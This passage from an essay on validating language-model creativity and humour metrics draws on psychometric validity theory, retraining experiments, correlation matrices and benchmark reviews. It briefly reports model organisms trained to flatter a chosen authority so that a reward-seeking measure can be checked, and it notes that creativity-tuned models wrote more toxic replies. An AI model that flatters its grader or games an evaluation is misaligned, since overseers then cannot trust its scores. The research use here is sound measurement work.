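Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, tried to prevent this loss by changing what preference training rewards. They collected more than 200,000 human answers to creativity tests, with ratings, and made 42,058 English pairs of a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer to the same prompt. Ordinary preference tuning gives every pair equal importance. Their method multiplies each pair's contribution by a weight that depends on the better answer:

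weight = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

The developer chooses a, b, c and d. Diversity is an answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the prompt. Novelty compares how widely the words in the answer vary in meaning with how widely the words in those other answers do. Surprise is how improbable the text is under another language model, and quality is a score from a model trained to predict people's preferences.

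Scoring each property separately reveals trade-offs that a single creativity score would hide. When the team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, rewarding one property generally produced the highest score for that property. Adding a reward for quality improved quality but reduced the other property the team was targeting.

Each part can still be a poor measure. The novelty formula ignores whether an answer's words are more or less similar to one another than usual, so an answer with unusually similar words can count as novel. Surprise is essentially perplexity, which Lu and colleagues found barely distinguished more creative texts from less creative ones. For novelty, diversity and surprise, Ismayilzada and colleagues also evaluated the trained models with the same formulas they had rewarded in training. Under Goodhart's law, a rising score is least informative in that situation.

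They therefore also asked people to compare answers, without saying that AI had written them. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four comparison models, including GPT-4o, on creativity, while the version that was also rewarded for quality did slightly worse. The test used only four sentence-completion prompts and 320 comparisons, or about 16 for each pair of models. It is evidence of a gain on sentence completion, but not on stories or poems. The researchers also noticed that the new models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic replies, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. None of the four scores measured this side effect.

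## How can the validity of such a metric be tested?

A developer who trains a model to raise a score needs separate evidence that the model has improved. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had tests for traits such as anxiety but no certain measure to check them against. Their methods also work for language models, and retraining a model allows a further test that is seldom possible with people.

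### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends, and patients with anxiety disorders should score highly. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career goals. Checking these predictions can make one interpretation much more credible than the other, but never certain.

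Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that two tests can correlate highly because they share either one. They therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their cases was a 1936 study of a social intelligence test that included a section on sense of humour. That section correlated at about 0.30 with two other sections of the same test, but at 0.48 with comprehension and 0.40 with vocabulary, both from a test of mental alertness. HumorBench has the same problem, since models' ranks on it resemble their ranks on reasoning tests.

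*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid if the trait exists and changes in it cause the scores to change. Correlation alone doesn't meet this standard. Suppose stronger models tell better jokes and also write longer replies. Reply length would then correlate with funniness across models, but making one model funnier wouldn't change the length of its replies.

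### Retraining as a test

Cronbach and Meehl thought that changing something and repeating the test was more powerful than simply repeating it. They cited the psychologist Harold Gulliksen on coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's score on a mental test and their schoolwork, the higher score counts in the test's favour. If it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

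Psychologists can rarely make someone much more extraverted to see whether a questionnaire score rises, but developers can retrain a language model. This lets researchers test directly whether changing a trait changes the score. They train the target trait and check that the score rises, train a different trait and check that the score doesn't rise, and vary the strength of the training to see whether the score changes with it.

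The table shows invented changes on a 5-point scale for two humour scores, P and Q.

| Training | Funniness, rated by people | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Warmth | 0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Humour, light | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Humour, medium | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Humour, heavy | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

A researcher who compared only the original and heavily trained models would find that both scores rose by 0.9, exactly as much as funniness. The other rows show that Q rises after almost any training. The neutral row is needed because training itself can change a model's behaviour, as Baines and colleagues found when their control adapter made Llama apologise for correct answers.

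In practice, a score can show that a model was trained without tracking how much training it received. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) tested models trained to make ecologically sound decisions. Its behavioural score clearly separated trained models from untrained ones, but among the trained models it fell as the amount of training increased. A second measure, the gap between a model's immediate and considered choices, had a rank correlation of only 0.50 with the amount of training across three versions. Three versions are too few, since chance would put them in the right order one time in six, compared with one in 24 for four versions. More training doesn't guarantee more of the trait, so the score should track the measured change in behaviour rather than the number of training examples.

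Prompting is an easier way to change a model, but it gives weaker evidence. *MindShift* (2025) used prompts to raise or lower models' scores on the scales of the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. It concluded that the test was valid for language models, largely because the scores moved as expected. Cronbach and Meehl would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. They mention studies that told people to "make yourself look good to an employer", and they say a large change under such instructions limits what the score can show about typical behaviour.

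### Evidence that the trait changed

The main difficulty is knowing whether the trait changed without relying on the score being tested. For funniness, the obvious evidence is how people react to jokes when they don't know which version of the model wrote each one. The test should use new prompts and exclude any judge model that supplied the training reward.

Some researchers avoid part of the problem by training a model to have a property they can recognise easily. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used model organisms to check a measure of whom a model tries to please. Each one had learned to flatter a particular authority, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and a measure that always pointed to the grader would have failed the test.

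*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows how to check that training worked. The researchers used a judge model to look for each trained quirk in replies to 435 prompts that should bring it out and 1,000 control prompts that shouldn't. They first tested the judge on 500 labelled prompts, and its verdicts matched the labels almost perfectly. In directly trained models, the quirk appeared in at most 1% of the control replies. A judge is unlikely to do as well on funniness, because people disagree about jokes.

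*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that models with the same rate of trained behaviour could differ substantially in other ways, depending on how they were trained. A humour score should therefore respond to more than one kind of humour training. If it rises only when the training includes text in which the model calls itself funny, it probably measures how the model describes itself.

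Human ratings are imperfect too, but an imperfect measure can help to establish a better one. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first had reason to trust because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It became the standard because it proved more consistent than touch and fitted physical laws better. A judge model could one day replace a small panel of raters in the same way, if its scores predicted the reactions of large audiences better than the panel's did.

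### The chatbot trained to be funnier

In the invented example of the chatbot trained to be funnier, the questionnaire and the judge model both suggested a clear improvement. But people preferred the new version's joke in only 51% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 56%. Even 56% would correspond to an Elo lead of about 42 points, compared with 147 points from the judge model.

Both automated scores therefore rose much more than funniness, which may not have risen at all. This is evidence against using the scores to approve this update, but it doesn't show whether they would rise for a model that had become funnier, because the team hasn't produced one. To find out, the team could train another version on jokes that people had preferred, confirm with new raters that it is funnier, and only then look at the two scores. Some of those raters should hear ten jokes in a row, since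 the first update also made the chatbot repeat itself.

### A matrix of two traits and three methods

The team could also test whether its measures separate humour from warmth. Suppose it trains 60 versions of the chatbot, varying the amounts of humour and warmth training independently, and measures both traits in every version by questionnaire, judge model and human ratings. The table shows invented correlations across the 60 versions, with each measure's reliability in brackets. Correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

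| | Humour, questionnaire | Warmth, questionnaire | Humour, judge | Warmth, judge | Humour, people | Warmth, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Warmth, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Humour, judge | **0.45** | 0.35 | (0.85) | | | |
| Warmth, judge | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Humour, people | **0.15** | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.15 | (0.40) | |
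| Warmth, people | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The bold figures measure convergent validity. The judge's ratings agree fairly well with people's ratings for warmth (0.60) and less well for humour (0.40). Scores on the humour questionnaire agree somewhat with the judge's ratings (0.45) but hardly at all with people's (0.15), so a team that checked the questionnaire only against the judge would have been misled about its validity.

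For discriminant validity, each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same two methods. The judge's warmth score passes, because 0.60 is higher than 0.45 and 0.15. Its humour score fails narrowly, because it correlates at 0.40 with people's ratings of humour and at 0.45 with their ratings of warmth. The judge may be giving higher humour scores to friendly responses.

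Campbell and Fiske also wanted measurements of the same trait by different methods to correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. The humour questionnaire fails this test badly. Its highest correlation, 0.60, is with the warmth questionnaire, perhaps because some versions describe themselves favourably on everything. People's ratings of humour and warmth correlate at only 0.20, so the two traits are distinct enough for a good test to separate them.

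These standards are hard to meet even for tests of people. In data on trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best available, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings, and the correlations for most other traits were lower. High correlations are easier to get with the 60 invented versions than with those trainees, because the versions are deliberately trained to vary widely in humour and warmth. The correlations would probably be lower among ordinary releases, which differ less.

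A shared method can inflate these correlations, especially when that method is scoring by a judge model. Desai and colleagues divided AI benchmarks into those scored by a judge model and those scored in other ways. Belonging to the same group strongly predicted whether two benchmarks ranked models similarly, but being about the same concept made no detectable difference.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

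Random error lowers correlations, so a comparison between two figures in the matrix can be unfair if one involves a noisier measure. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the matrix, reliability is 0.40 for people's humour ratings, 0.70 for their warmth ratings and 0.85 for the judge's humour score. The judge's score correlates more strongly with people's warmth ratings (0.45) than with their humour ratings (0.40), but correcting for unreliability reverses the order. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.85 × 0.40) = 0.69 with humour and 0.45 / √(0.85 × 0.70) = 0.58 with warmth. The judge's apparent confusion of humour with warmth could therefore come from the raters' disagreements about jokes, and the team should collect more ratings before rejecting the judge.

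When Contreras applied the correction to his models' self-reports, the correlation with human ratings rose to 0.71 for verbosity. The correlations for the other four traits stayed between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise doesn't explain why those self-reports failed to match the human ratings.

The correction widens the confidence interval as it raises the estimate, so the result is no more certain. For verbosity, dividing both ends of the interval, −0.18 and 0.70, by √0.31 to allow for noise in the ratings gives −0.32 to 1.26, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the judge and the raters both favour long replies, the correction will magnify that shared bias along with any real agreement.

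A correlation can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory test of creative problem-solving would suggest that at least 36% of it reflects creativity. They preferred such estimates to judging a test either valid or invalid.

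### How many models are enough?

Studies that compare models usually have small samples. To check whether a correlation r across n models could be due to chance, researchers calculate

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 25 models, a correlation (r) must be at least 0.40 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level (t above 2.07 or below −2.07). The last column of this table gives the true correlation that a study would need to get a significant result 80% of the time.

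| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If the true correlation is 0.40, a study of 25 models has about an even chance of detecting it. The correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour can be expected to be about 0.20 at most, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 194 models. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models tested.

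Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 25 models can find a significant positive correlation only if its estimate is at least twice the true value. Testing many traits makes false positives more likely. With five independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%.

Retraining helps because it lets a researcher make many versions of one model that differ in known ways. But even 60 versions of one chatbot provide evidence about only that chatbot. To support a claim about language models in general, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment on several models from different companies.

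### A procedure

These checks are most useful in order of cost, since a metric that fails a cheap one may not be worth an expensive one.

1. Define the construct and the use. The chatbot team might define humour as making adult users laugh in casual conversation, and plan to use the score to decide whether to release an update. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a definition leaves out and measuring its components separately, because a single score could hide a gain in puns and a loss in satire.

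2. Run trivial baselines. The team could score a program that always tells the same good joke, another that pads every joke with exclamation marks, and a third that gives the same answer to every questionnaire item. Random nouns have beaten leading models on a creativity test, so a baseline can expose a serious fault.

3. Change irrelevant details. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reworded items, reversed the order of the answer options and replaced a colon with a question mark. Models mostly coped with the small changes but became much less consistent when the options were in reverse order. The researchers also gave the reworded items to 150 people, since people don't answer two wordings identically either.

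4. Compare methods. A matrix needs at least two traits, and at least one method should involve people. A team that can't test dozens of models itself can run a new benchmark on some of the 53 models in the data that Desai and colleagues have released, then compare the rankings.

5. Predict held-out behaviour. The team should write down what the score predicts before it collects replies to new prompts, as Contreras did by registering his study in advance. The prompts belong in separate conversations, because even the intention questionnaire used by Kocielnik and colleagues lost much of its link with behaviour outside a shared one.

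6. Intervene by training. This means training the target trait at several strengths, training a different trait, training on neutral text, and having people check what changed.

7. Recheck after each new generation of models. Newer models may have seen the test items in their training data, and the judge itself may have been replaced. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and their main findings held for both groups. A particular humour score could still fail on the next generation, so it is worth keeping some items secret for the recheck.

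### What reviews find

Few benchmarks undergo such tests. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area. About 35% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, 32% included a human baseline and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

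The 53% that offered evidence of validity is a generous count because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who examined the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa). The review excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, such as AA-PersonalityBench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a separate review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity and the risk that developers will game the tests.

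Psychologists have not solved this problem either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A questionnaire may not be valid even for people, however long it has been used with them.

### The objection to human tests

Some researchers object to giving psychological tests to language models at all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that a personality test is calibrated for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and that its traits summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ, so a model's score needs a new justification.

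They also argue that claims about human-like personality are too hard to refute. People's average scores on one Big Five test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, near the middle of the scale. A program that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle when half the items are reverse-scored. Researchers can call a model human-like if its scores match people's, and say it has a different personality if they don't.

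*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the causal definition of validity, which requires the trait to exist in whatever takes the test. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but human anxiety involves an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can be harmed. Nobody has established that current language models have these.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, but Contreras's results show that new items alone won't be enough. Retraining can answer part of the objection, because it doesn't require a model's extraversion to be the same thing as a person's. A developer can define extraversion as starting new topics and talking at length, train a model to do both, and check whether its score rises. A rise would show that the score tracks talkative replies, but it wouldn't justify saying that the model is more extraverted than 80%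 of people.

The objection is weakest against humour scores based on an audience's reactions. A joke can be funny whether or not its author has a sense of humour, so the test requires people who laugh but no assumptions about what the model feels.
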